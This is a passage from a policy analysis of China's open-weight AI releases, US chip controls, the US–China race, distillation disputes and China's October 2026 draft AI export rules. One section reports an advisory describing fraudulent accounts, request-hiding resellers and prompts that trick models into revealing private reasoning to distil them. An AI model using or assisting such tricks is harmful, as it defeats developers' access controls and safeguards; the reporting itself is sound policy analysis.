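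Chinese releases grew more ambitious as the controls tightened over the next two years, as we would expect if they were a response to the controls. But this trend continued after Washington relaxed the rules in August 2025 and again in January 2026. That is only weak evidence against the explanation, because permission to sell chips doesn't mean that many reach China.

Alibaba opened its best model in August 2026 with no sign that it had lost access to chips, which counts against the theory that the releases are a response to chip controls. DeepSeek's behaviour is more ambiguous. It published V4 while acknowledging that it was short of hardware, and V4.1-Flash in September, around the time it had expected the shortage to ease. V4.1-Flash was much smaller, so DeepSeek may still have been limiting its use of hardware.

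No one can yet say how DeepSeek would behave with plenty of chips. Paul Triolo, cited by Graylin and colleagues, forecasts that Chinese developers will have more chips for both training and inference by the end of 2026, but the Council on Foreign Relations expects the shortage to get worse because demand is growing so quickly. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, though it was published by a minor news site and may not be reliable. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek would have about ten times as many Huawei chips as Liang reportedly described. If DeepSeek still published its best models after that, scarcity could hardly be its main reason.

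The November restrictions on rented computing are a less useful test. A laboratory that loses its rented chips has more reason to let others run its models, but it also has fewer chips to train them on, so it may have less to publish. If the Chinese government limits exports of AI technology at the same time, it will be hard to tell which government's policy caused any change in the releases.

### Why give everyone permission?

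A chip shortage better explains why a company would want others to run its model than why it would let anyone download it, and the difference is large. A laboratory that needed help with inference could get the same relief by licensing its weights privately to a dozen cloud companies for a fee. It wouldn't have to let strangers alter the model or sell it without paying the laboratory.

Early Chinese licences were somewhat more restrictive. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba limited its largest Qwen 2.5 model and one small one to research use, and that DeepSeek's V3 licence restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Qwen3 and R1, both released in 2025, had much more permissive licences. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the change mainly to competition among open models, and also to researchers' wish for credibility in the global AI community. Private contracts also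 take time and require partners who have heard of the company, so a little-known start-up may have found a public release easier. That reason is commercial, though a shortage of chips would make it more pressing.

The licence terms that Moonshot and Alibaba introduced in the summer of 2026 also fit this explanation poorly. They apply to the largest hosts, which have the most chips to spare, and a laboratory that mainly wanted others to run its inference would try not to deter those companies. Moonshot and Alibaba may still have wanted help with inference, but by then they also wanted the hosts to pay them.

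### How much do the controls explain?

US chip controls explain how Chinese developers design their models better than why they publish them. DeepSeek's engineers describe in detail how they adapted V3 to the H800's limits. Looking at Chinese hardware in general, Cunningham similarly concludes that export controls increasingly affect how developers design models and clusters rather than whether they can build them.

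How much chip controls explain the decision to publish depends on the company. Chip scarcity probably mattered a lot to DeepSeek, which let its own service stay slow while outside hosts took most of the growth. It may also have mattered to Moonshot and Z.ai, but there is less evidence about how they divide their chips. It explains very little about Alibaba, which had the most infrastructure and started publishing early. Kotasthane and colleagues conclude that inference constraints are "at most, a secondary factor", which seems right for Alibaba but too dismissive for DeepSeek.

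Kotasthane and colleagues also cite a March 2026 report from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission calls China's open-source strategy "not a second-best adaptation to semiconductor export controls, but a coherent doctrine". The evidence on chips supports the claim that the strategy is not a second-best adaptation, but not the claim that it is a coherent doctrine. Alibaba's changes of course in 2026 look more like responses to its market than steps in a doctrine.

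If Washington had never restricted chips, DeepSeek and Moonshot would still have been newcomers with less money than their American rivals. Judging by Mistral's example, they would probably have published some of their models anyway. With more chips, the two companies would have served more of their own users and might have started charging outside hosts sooner. Alibaba would probably have published Qwen in either case. By this estimate, the controls made Chinese releases more frequent and the models cheaper to run, but most of the releases would have happened without them.

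## Do the releases show a strategy of racing first?

The releases could still reflect a national strategy even if each company has its own reasons for publishing. On the race-first reading, Beijing lets the releases continue because they help China win, and a government that intent on winning would not agree to slow down.

### Who makes the case

American AI companies took up this argument soon after DeepSeek released R1. In a March 2025 submission to the White House's science office, OpenAI (2025) described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and predicted that China would spread such systems by coercing countries that need AI tools and money for infrastructure. That June, Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), called AI "the space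 race of the 21st century" as he opened a committee hearing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the US and its allies must stay ahead of the CCP and have only a limited time to set the terms of the competition.

OpenAI's date matches the 2030 target in China's 2017 plan. OpenAI's description of DeepSeek is less well supported, because DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic also sell closed models that compete with the Chinese releases. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that these companies would benefit from more scrutiny of open models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that this could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest firms. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an article in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses Anthropic of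 treating its beliefs about China as doctrine. But Anthropic does not want to ban open weights. In July 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop large-scale copying of model outputs, and test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The argument that China puts racing first doesn't have to rely on these companies. Beijing knows that open models carry risks, and it could stop the most capable releases, but it has let them continue as the models grew. It presumably expects to gain something by doing so. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a March paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives the best account of what China might gain.

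### The two loops

Luong's first loop is about model adoption. When a laboratory publishes its weights, many developers adapt them because they are free and easy to alter. Some developers share their versions, and other laboratories learn from these or build on the original. The next generation of models is therefore better and attracts more users.

DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen and said the result could beat OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance turned another Qwen model into a video-captioning tool that was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Using data from Epoch AI, Luong counts 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622.

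The second loop is in industry. A factory fine-tunes an open model for one job, such as spotting faulty parts. As the model works, it produces records of real products and mistakes that nobody could collect from the internet. Engineers use those records to improve the model, which can then take on harder jobs and produce richer data.

Small models connect the two loops. Developers adapt open models into a growing supply of cheap, specialised ones, which Chinese factories, warehouses and robot makers can use. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who found that small models can handle most of the routine steps in an AI agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Small models also need fewer advanced chips, so Luong argues that US chip controls do little to slow the second loop.

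The evidence for the first loop is stronger. Chinese models have spread widely, and Chinese laboratories build on one another's work. But developers receive nothing back from a download, so they learn only from what users choose to publish or report.

The second loop is more of a forecast. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved just over 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year, but this doesn't show that the factory's data reached anyone who trains models. Companies have reasons to keep such data to themselves, and Luong quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, describing China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". Luong also cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3% of people in China used AI in late 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though Microsoft had less complete data for China. Factories in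 Germany or Mexico can also download Qwen, so any Chinese advantage in the second loop would come from having more factories.

Luong also writes that it is "an open question" whether China's approach is a preference or an adaptation to necessity, whereas Kotasthane and colleagues quote the commission as calling the open strategy a coherent doctrine.

### Two different races

People who say that China is racing may mean a race to superintelligence or a race for users, technical standards and industrial use. The race to superintelligence matters most if the first to build it gains a lasting advantage over everyone else. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions that premise and warns that a strategy built on it could do more harm than the threat it addresses. The other race resembles the competition over mobile networks or electric cars. It has no finish line, and several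 countries can do well in it.

Luong's two loops describe the second race. Luong says China expects to lead through widespread use and steady improvement rather than "a single breakthrough model".

| Fact | Race to superintelligence | Race for users, standards and industry |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies publish hundreds of small, cheap models | Little support | Strong support |
| Moonshot and Alibaba publish their largest models | Counts against it | Some support |
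| The AI Plus policy promotes use across the economy | Little support | Strong support |
| The state pays heavily for domestic chipmaking | Some support | Some support |
| Companies train on the outputs of US models | Supports catching up more than overtaking | Some support |
| Some laboratory leaders say AGI is their goal | Some support | Little support |

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) writes that they see AI as a general-purpose technology for improving manufacturing, health care, research and public services. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a similar bet that models tailored to particular commercial needs will pay off sooner than frontier models.

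Spending seems to confirm this. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, though another estimate of the Chinese figure is as high as $98 billion. Luong also compares the largest training runs of that year. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

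But a country that can't buy enough chips will spend less on frontier training whether or not it wants to win the race. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on deployment largely to US export controls, and Chan cites shortages of computing power and capital as well as Beijing's own priorities. If the shortages matter most, China could turn towards the frontier once it has the hardware. The spending gap, like the releases, is therefore poor evidence of whether Beijing has chosen to race.

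There is strong evidence that China is competing for users and industrial adoption. But a government that wants factories across Southeast Asia to use its companies' models could still be willing to limit systems far more capable than those factories need.

### The distillation dispute

American officials see a more aggressive kind of competition in Chinese companies' use of distillation to train their models. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. The answers may include worked reasoning or examples of using software tools to carry out a task. Developers everywhere do this, often with their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of service.

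OpenAI told the House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In April the White House accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale campaigns. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

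The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' claims that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models from mid-2025, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies describe fraudulent accounts, resellers who hide where requests come from, and prompts that trick a model into revealing its private reasoning. They also object to the $5.6 million training cost given for DeepSeek's V3, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

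The advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop reports that the agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy. That inference is weak, because six competing companies could each discover on their own that copying answers is cheap. The agencies say only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which would mean that Beijing tolerated the practice, as it has tolerated the releases.

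China has denied the accusation and defended distillation itself. In July 2026, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, the Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and said that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a summary of CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It answered the September advisory similarly. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation neutral and common, said that some US companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, but also offered talks. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the dispute as a sign of American unease about Chinese open models.

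Chinese officials were somewhat more flexible in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official. They made no concrete commitments.

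The Reuters journalists also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. They found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they found no instructions in them for companies to distil American models. Some of the distillation was done openly. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further.

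Sources disagree on how much of China's progress distillation explains. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan agrees that distillation doesn't fully explain the progress, because it can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognise real innovations in the Chinese papers. The draft report *China's AI Policies* adds that American companies' own figures show quite modest access to the models they say DeepSeek copied.

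The amounts are hard to interpret. Just Security reports Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion that Luong lists for training Qwen3-Max. But a company can use distilled answers in the later stages of training, where a few thousand good examples can noticeably change how a model behaves. Distillation could therefore explain a large share of the improvement on particular skills, such as coding, while supplying a tiny share of the data.

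The dispute is good evidence that Chinese companies badly want to catch up. It is much weaker evidence of a plan to reach superintelligence first, because distillation mainly helps a follower catch up with a leader. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also doubts that the resulting abilities will last as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The companies would have the same reasons to distil even if Beijing were willing to sign a treaty on superintelligence.

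### Why publish in a winner-take-all race?

If China were racing to build superintelligence first, it would be strange to publish its best models, because the weights and technical reports are available to everyone, including the American laboratories it would have to beat.

Giving away methods is the more serious loss. As an illustration, suppose an American laboratory has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and the Chinese laboratory finds a way to double what each chip achieves. If it keeps the method secret, the American lead in effective computing power shrinks from tenfold to fivefold. If it publishes the method and the American laboratory adopts it, the lead returns to tenfold. Both laboratories are better off, but the Chinese one has lost its relative gain, which is what matters when only the winner benefits.

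Luong credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularising large mixture-of-experts designs in open models and step-by-step reasoning, both now standard in leading models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now also build products on Chinese open models.

Meta, by contrast, moved toward closed models once it became worried about rivals. Luong cites reports that it planned to keep its next flagship model closed, partly because Chinese laboratories had used Llama to speed up their own work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly said the company would not open-source models capable of superintelligence.

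One reply is that a follower loses little by publishing. OpenAI already has stronger models than Kimi K3, so K3's weights are of limited use to it, while Chinese laboratories gain a lot by learning from one another. This reply is convincing for weights but less so for methods. It also weakens the race-first case, because a cautious follower with little to lose would publish as readily as a reckless one, and the releases don't show which kind China is. A government that wanted only the benefits of sharing could also have its laboratories exchange models privately.

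Another reply is that free models reduce the revenue American laboratories use to buy chips. Alvin Wang Graylin told DW that Kimi K3 "commoditizes frontier models", because for 98% of customers a small difference in knowledge isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. If enough customers switched, those laboratories would have less to spend on the next training run, and China would have slowed its rivals without building a better model.

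That could happen, but there was little sign of it before K3. Luong cites a RAND finding that US models received 93% of visits to leading language models' websites in August 2025. In December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. Chan reports that the four big US technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, far more than the year before, although free Chinese models were already common. Web visits don't capture use by the businesses Graylin had in mind, so these figures are inconclusive.

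This strategy would also make more sense for the state than for a company, which has to share the benefit of lower prices with its competitors. We would therefore expect a government with this plan to push reluctant companies to publish, but Beijing apparently didn't push ByteDance or Alibaba.

### What Chinese laboratories mean by AGI

Some Chinese laboratories say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that building AGI mattered more to him than profit. In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the company's first priority. If they mean the same thing by AGI as policymakers in Washington do, these statements are direct evidence of a race to superintelligence, at least among companies.

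The commission's 2024 report to Congress defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. Wu described a less demanding standard, AI that could do most of what people can do, and pointed to the huge share of the world economy that consists of wages. But OpenAI also defines AGI by economically valuable work, so Wu's definition doesn't make Alibaba's ambition any smaller than an American laboratory's.

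At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, Wu went further, calling AGI a starting point and naming artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass humans, as the eventual goal. He was also promoting a cloud business that would sell the computing for it. Even so, at least some Chinese companies want to build more than useful office software.

Official language is more ambiguous. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can be translated as AGI or as "general AI", and Luong explains that in Chinese documents it refers to broadly capable systems without equating them to human intelligence. The draft 15th Five-Year Plan included a promise to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence", and its examples were agents, models that handle several kinds of input, and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines). An American reader who sees "AGI" in a translation may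 therefore imagine a much more ambitious programme than the drafters intended.

Embodied AI could still connect the two races. Luong reports that many Chinese researchers expect to reach AGI through machines that learn from the physical world. Mu-ming Poo, a leading neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that language models need such experience to form an evolving picture of how the world works. If he is right, the factories and robots of the second loop would also be a way to build much more general systems with fewer frontier chips. That is a reason to watch Chinese robotics closely, but it adds little to the argument from open releases, because the valuable part would be the data from the machines, which companies can keep.

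### Travel limits and concentrated computing

Secrecy would be stronger evidence of a race to superintelligence than publication is. A government that expected one laboratory to decide the balance of power would probably restrict the movements of that laboratory's researchers, keep its methods secret and give it most of the country's chips.

In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, which China believed had happened when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

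These measures suggest that Beijing sees AI researchers as a strategic asset. Beijing would be somewhat more likely to take them if it were racing to superintelligence, but it also restricts travel by many officials and state-company employees whose work has nothing to do with AI. DeepSeek kept publishing its weights and detailed accounts of its methods after those reports. If DeepSeek was part of a secret race, the state was restricting its engineers' travel but still letting them publish much of what they knew.

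Computing power looks less concentrated than a sprint would require. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot train competing models on separate supplies of chips. Luong notes that data centres in provinces with cheap power were running at 20–30% of capacity, although some of that hardware may have been unsuitable for frontier training. A hidden state programme could also exist, but we could not learn about it from the public releases.

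Chan does see a "Manhattan Project-like" effort in China, aimed at chipmaking. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome US controls, and Chan cites reports that Chinese foundries want to raise advanced chip production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. A country would need those chips to race for superintelligence, but also to run ordinary AI in its factories after its main supplier had cut it off. According to Chan, the programme accelerated when the US imposed its restrictions.

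## Has Beijing begun to restrict open releases?

Beijing has started to build a system that could restrict open releases, but there are no reports so far of it stopping one. In October 2026 the government proposed export rules that could eventually keep the weights of frontier models inside China. It would have good reason to do so if it believed that these models would decide the balance of power. Under the current draft, though, companies could still publish even their strongest models after filing for a licence, and the government promises to grant those licences almost automatically.

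### From consultations to a draft

The press reported the plan in July 2026, a few days after Xi encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) describes a Financial Times report of 21 July that regulators, led by the Ministry of Commerce, were consulting chip companies and the AI companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about tighter export controls. The proposals covered models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from the same month that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

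Ministries had begun preparing the rules in the first half of the year, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm in Beijing who took part in the discussions told the account that officials kept revising some technical thresholds to keep up with the industry, and that the published draft addressed many of the companies' concerns. Lawyers quoted by a state-linked account are unlikely to criticize the draft, but its exemptions do protect most of what Chinese AI companies already do abroad.

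On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, proposing to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the ministries appear not to have issued a final version by early December. Effective immediately, and until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the listed technologies.

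Some people in China called the announcement an "AI ban" and asked whether the country was closing the door. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian responded that DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had registered, published their technology and licensed it for use overseas. English-language coverage made this sound like a formal clearance. Stan (2026) is headlined *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) calls the registration an approval. Yuyuan Tantian wrote only that the companies had completed the registration formalities, and the announcement describes no step at which officials approve or refuse a registration.

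It isn't clear what the two companies released. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), which repeats the news, names no model or product. DeepSeek had published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models, around 20 October, so the registration may have covered DeepInfer, the October update of V4.1-Flash, or both. Either way, the process took six days at most. A state-linked account trying to calm the industry would naturally pick two cases that went smoothly, and we can't infer from them how officials would treat a model that worried them.

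### What the draft covers

The catalogue has two classes of technology. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. Rong Zhihui (2026) gives the clearest account of the AI thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Guangzhou magazine 南风窗.

The prohibited class includes models trained on China's "core data", the legal category for data most important to national security, and then used to provide a service. It also includes AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and altering it to avoid detection, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

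Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, are restricted whatever their size, as is AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. Agent technology is restricted if, for example, it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose among at least 200 outside tools, in each case with a required level of accuracy. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists design technology for stacked AI chips, which is unrelated to publishing models.

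For general-purpose models, the important entry restricts a large model's "core technology" if the model meets any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks in the global top ten.

In practice, core technology must include the weights, because the ministry counts installing a restricted model on foreign servers as an export. The size and compute tests are fairly easy to apply. The ranking test is vaguer, and Rong does not name a leaderboard. A model can rank in the top ten for coding and well outside it for cyber attacks, as Kimi K3's results showed. Its rank also depends on whether the ranking counts each version of a competitor's model separately.

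The ministry's spokesperson told reporters (2026) that restricted technology counts as exported when it leaves China. A customer in Brazil can therefore use a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app without an export taking place, because the weights don't move. The ministry also excludes small models that run on the user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does count as an export, but a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence because the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

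Several Chinese laboratories rely on hardware they rent abroad, and a rented data centre in Malaysia may not count as the company's "own cloud". The ministry extends the same lenient treatment to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas, and to joint research that uses foreign resources. Whether ordinary rental qualifies will depend on the final wording. The Dacheng lawyers told Yuyuan Tantian that they were waiting for clearer operating guidance.

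### Does publishing a new model need permission?

The ministry makes two promises about open source that seem to conflict. It says the controls do not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open source or academic papers, but it also promises automatic licences to companies that export AI technology by open-sourcing it. If open source is exempt, it is hard to see why anyone would need a licence.

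The two promises apply at different times. A model is not in the public domain until a company publishes it, so the exemption can't cover the initial release. Publishing a restricted model needs a licence because it lets people abroad obtain the model, which is a transfer out of China. Once the weights are public, the exemption applies and anyone can copy, host or alter them without asking Beijing. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarises the draft the same way: past open releases fall outside the rules, and future ones are eligible for automatic licences.

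So the first publication of a model above the thresholds would need permission, which officials are promising in advance to give. The ministry says the system will "basically" work as 即报即出, roughly "report it and export it". The word "basically" leaves officials some room, but a company could reasonably expect to publish on its own schedule.

The alternative, an ordinary export licence, would be much slower. China's regulations on technology trade have long given officials 30 working days to review an application to export restricted technology, and another 15 to decide on the licence after the parties sign a contract. Those two stages could take nine weeks in total, but Moonshot allowed only eleven days between launching Kimi K3 and its deadline for releasing the weights. Ordinary licences are also designed for a contract with a particular foreign buyer, which a public download doesn't have.

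| What a company does with a restricted model | Since 16 October | If the draft becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it, or runs it in China | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sells access abroad through an API, website or app | Nothing | Nothing |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Registers | Gets an automatic licence |
| Installs it on its own cloud abroad | Probably registers | Can get an automatic licence |
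| Installs a private copy on a foreign customer's servers | Registers | Needs an ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology, or control of the company, to a foreign owner | Registers | Needs an ordinary licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Nothing | Nothing |

The registration duty is light. A company has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list and, if it is, give the ministry details of the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. The duty also covers exports that were started but not finished by 16 October. These questions fit a sale better than a public release, which anyone could receive. Still, the ministry should learn of a major open release before it happens, which no previous export rule required.

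A company would face closer scrutiny for selling a private copy of a model to one bank in Frankfurt than for releasing it publicly, as under the Biden administration's abandoned rule on closed models. A developer could avoid the paperwork by publishing the model. Leaving that option open would be a serious mistake if the drafters mainly wanted to keep strong models out of foreign hands, so that probably wasn't their main aim.

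Liu Hongmei, one of the Dacheng lawyers, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply to export restricted technologies but can't export prohibited ones. The promise of automatic licences for open-source releases therefore shouldn't help a company whose model trained on core data. The ban on malicious-code technology could matter more. It seems to be aimed at specialised hacking tools, but a strong general model can also write malicious code. If officials decided that such a model was prohibited, they could stop its release without changing the rest of the rules. There is no sign so far that they intend to read the ban so broadly.

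### Which models meet the tests?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the size limit, so its core technology would be restricted if Moonshot had kept the model closed. The weights are exempt because Moonshot published them in July. A successor of similar size would need an automatic licence.

| Model | Total parameters | Test it meets | Weights public? | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
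| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Size | Yes, text-only version | Published version exempt |
| Ernie 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Restricted |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten, according to Rong | Yes | Exempt |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | None today | Yes | Exempt |

The exemption covers only what a company has made public. The parts of Qwen3.8-Max that Alibaba offers only through its API presumably remain restricted, as do K3's training data and unpublished code.

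The compute test is much harder to meet, and DeepSeek V3 shows by how much. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to produce an output, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

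6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶. Zhao and colleagues' more detailed figure of 250 billion operations per token gives a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴, so the simpler estimate is close enough here. The model that set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025 was built on V3. A company could have trained V3 about 27 to 30 times without reaching the limit.

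More recent Chinese models are closer to the limit of 10²⁶ operations but probably still below it. Luong estimates that training Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about a seventh of the limit. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much data it used for Qwen3.8-Max, but the model has 95 billion active parameters. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, the figure Luong lists for Qwen3-Max, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. To reach the limit, Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion tokens, or much more computing after the main training run.

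The size test counts every parameter, while the compute estimate counts only the active ones, so a mixture-of-experts model can exceed the size limit long before it reaches the compute limit. For now, the size test is the most likely to cover large Chinese models. It is also the easiest to avoid, since a developer can build a smaller model, as DeepSeek did when it replaced V4-Pro. The ranking test can still cover those smaller models. GLM-5.3 matched Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index at about a quarter of the size, so a successor that Z.ai had not yet published could well qualify as restricted.

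### What is Beijing trying to prevent?

Of the possible reasons for the controls, an effort to stop valuable know-how from leaving the country fits the details best. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, says one purpose of the catalogue is to prevent the outflow of core technologies. It quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who argues that regular updates stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. The solar and biomedical entries in the same draft support this interpretation, because fears of AI escaping human control can't explain restrictions on perovskite solar cells. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, interprets the addition of battery technology that year as a sign that China was confident it led the world in that field. China doesn't lead in frontier AI,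 but it has technology of its own that foreign companies want to buy.

The start-up Manus became famous for an AI agent in the spring of 2025 and moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. According to Rong, Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, the state planning agency's investment-security office prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. Researchers at Fudan University criticised companies that developed technology in China, set up a shell in Singapore and then sold to an American buyer. Announcement No. 48 requires companies to register a change to foreign ownership or control, among other events, so officials would learn of a similar deal before it went through. Rong considers the Manus affair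 an important impetus for the new export controls.

The ranking test also makes more sense as a way to protect an advantage than to prevent harm. It covers the top ten models however weak or strong they are. A model that could help someone attack a power grid would drop out of the ranking once ten better ones appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, which suits trade secrets much better than hazards.

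The ministry itself stresses the danger of cyber misuse. Its spokesperson warned that AI that generates malicious code could attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and that criminals or other non-state groups might obtain it. Webster had expected officials to act once risks like this outweighed the benefits of openness, and he thought they might first see such risks in American models.

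Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in April 2026, may have been that warning. AsiaOne reports that models like Mythos worried Beijing, and that Chinese companies responded by trying to build their own versions. The ministries were preparing the draft in the same half-year. Surveillance inside China also can't contain the risk of an attack on Chinese infrastructure from abroad, so the sequence fits Webster's forecast quite well.

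The draft offers automatic licences for the next general-purpose open model, even though GLM-5.3 is already better at exploiting software flaws than any open model before it and foreign hackers can download it for free. Officials would be unlikely to be this lenient if they saw such models as an urgent cyber threat. More likely, they think specialised attack tools are dangerous enough to ban now, but not yet open models. By Webster's standard, the benefits of release still outweigh the risks.

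Bargaining with Washington may have played some part. The two governments argued over distillation for much of 2026, and when American officials threatened Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions, the ministry's spokesperson accused them of stigmatising those companies. Beijing can tighten a licensing system in retaliation or relax it in a deal. It used the catalogue this way in August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok. China added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, which gave it a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

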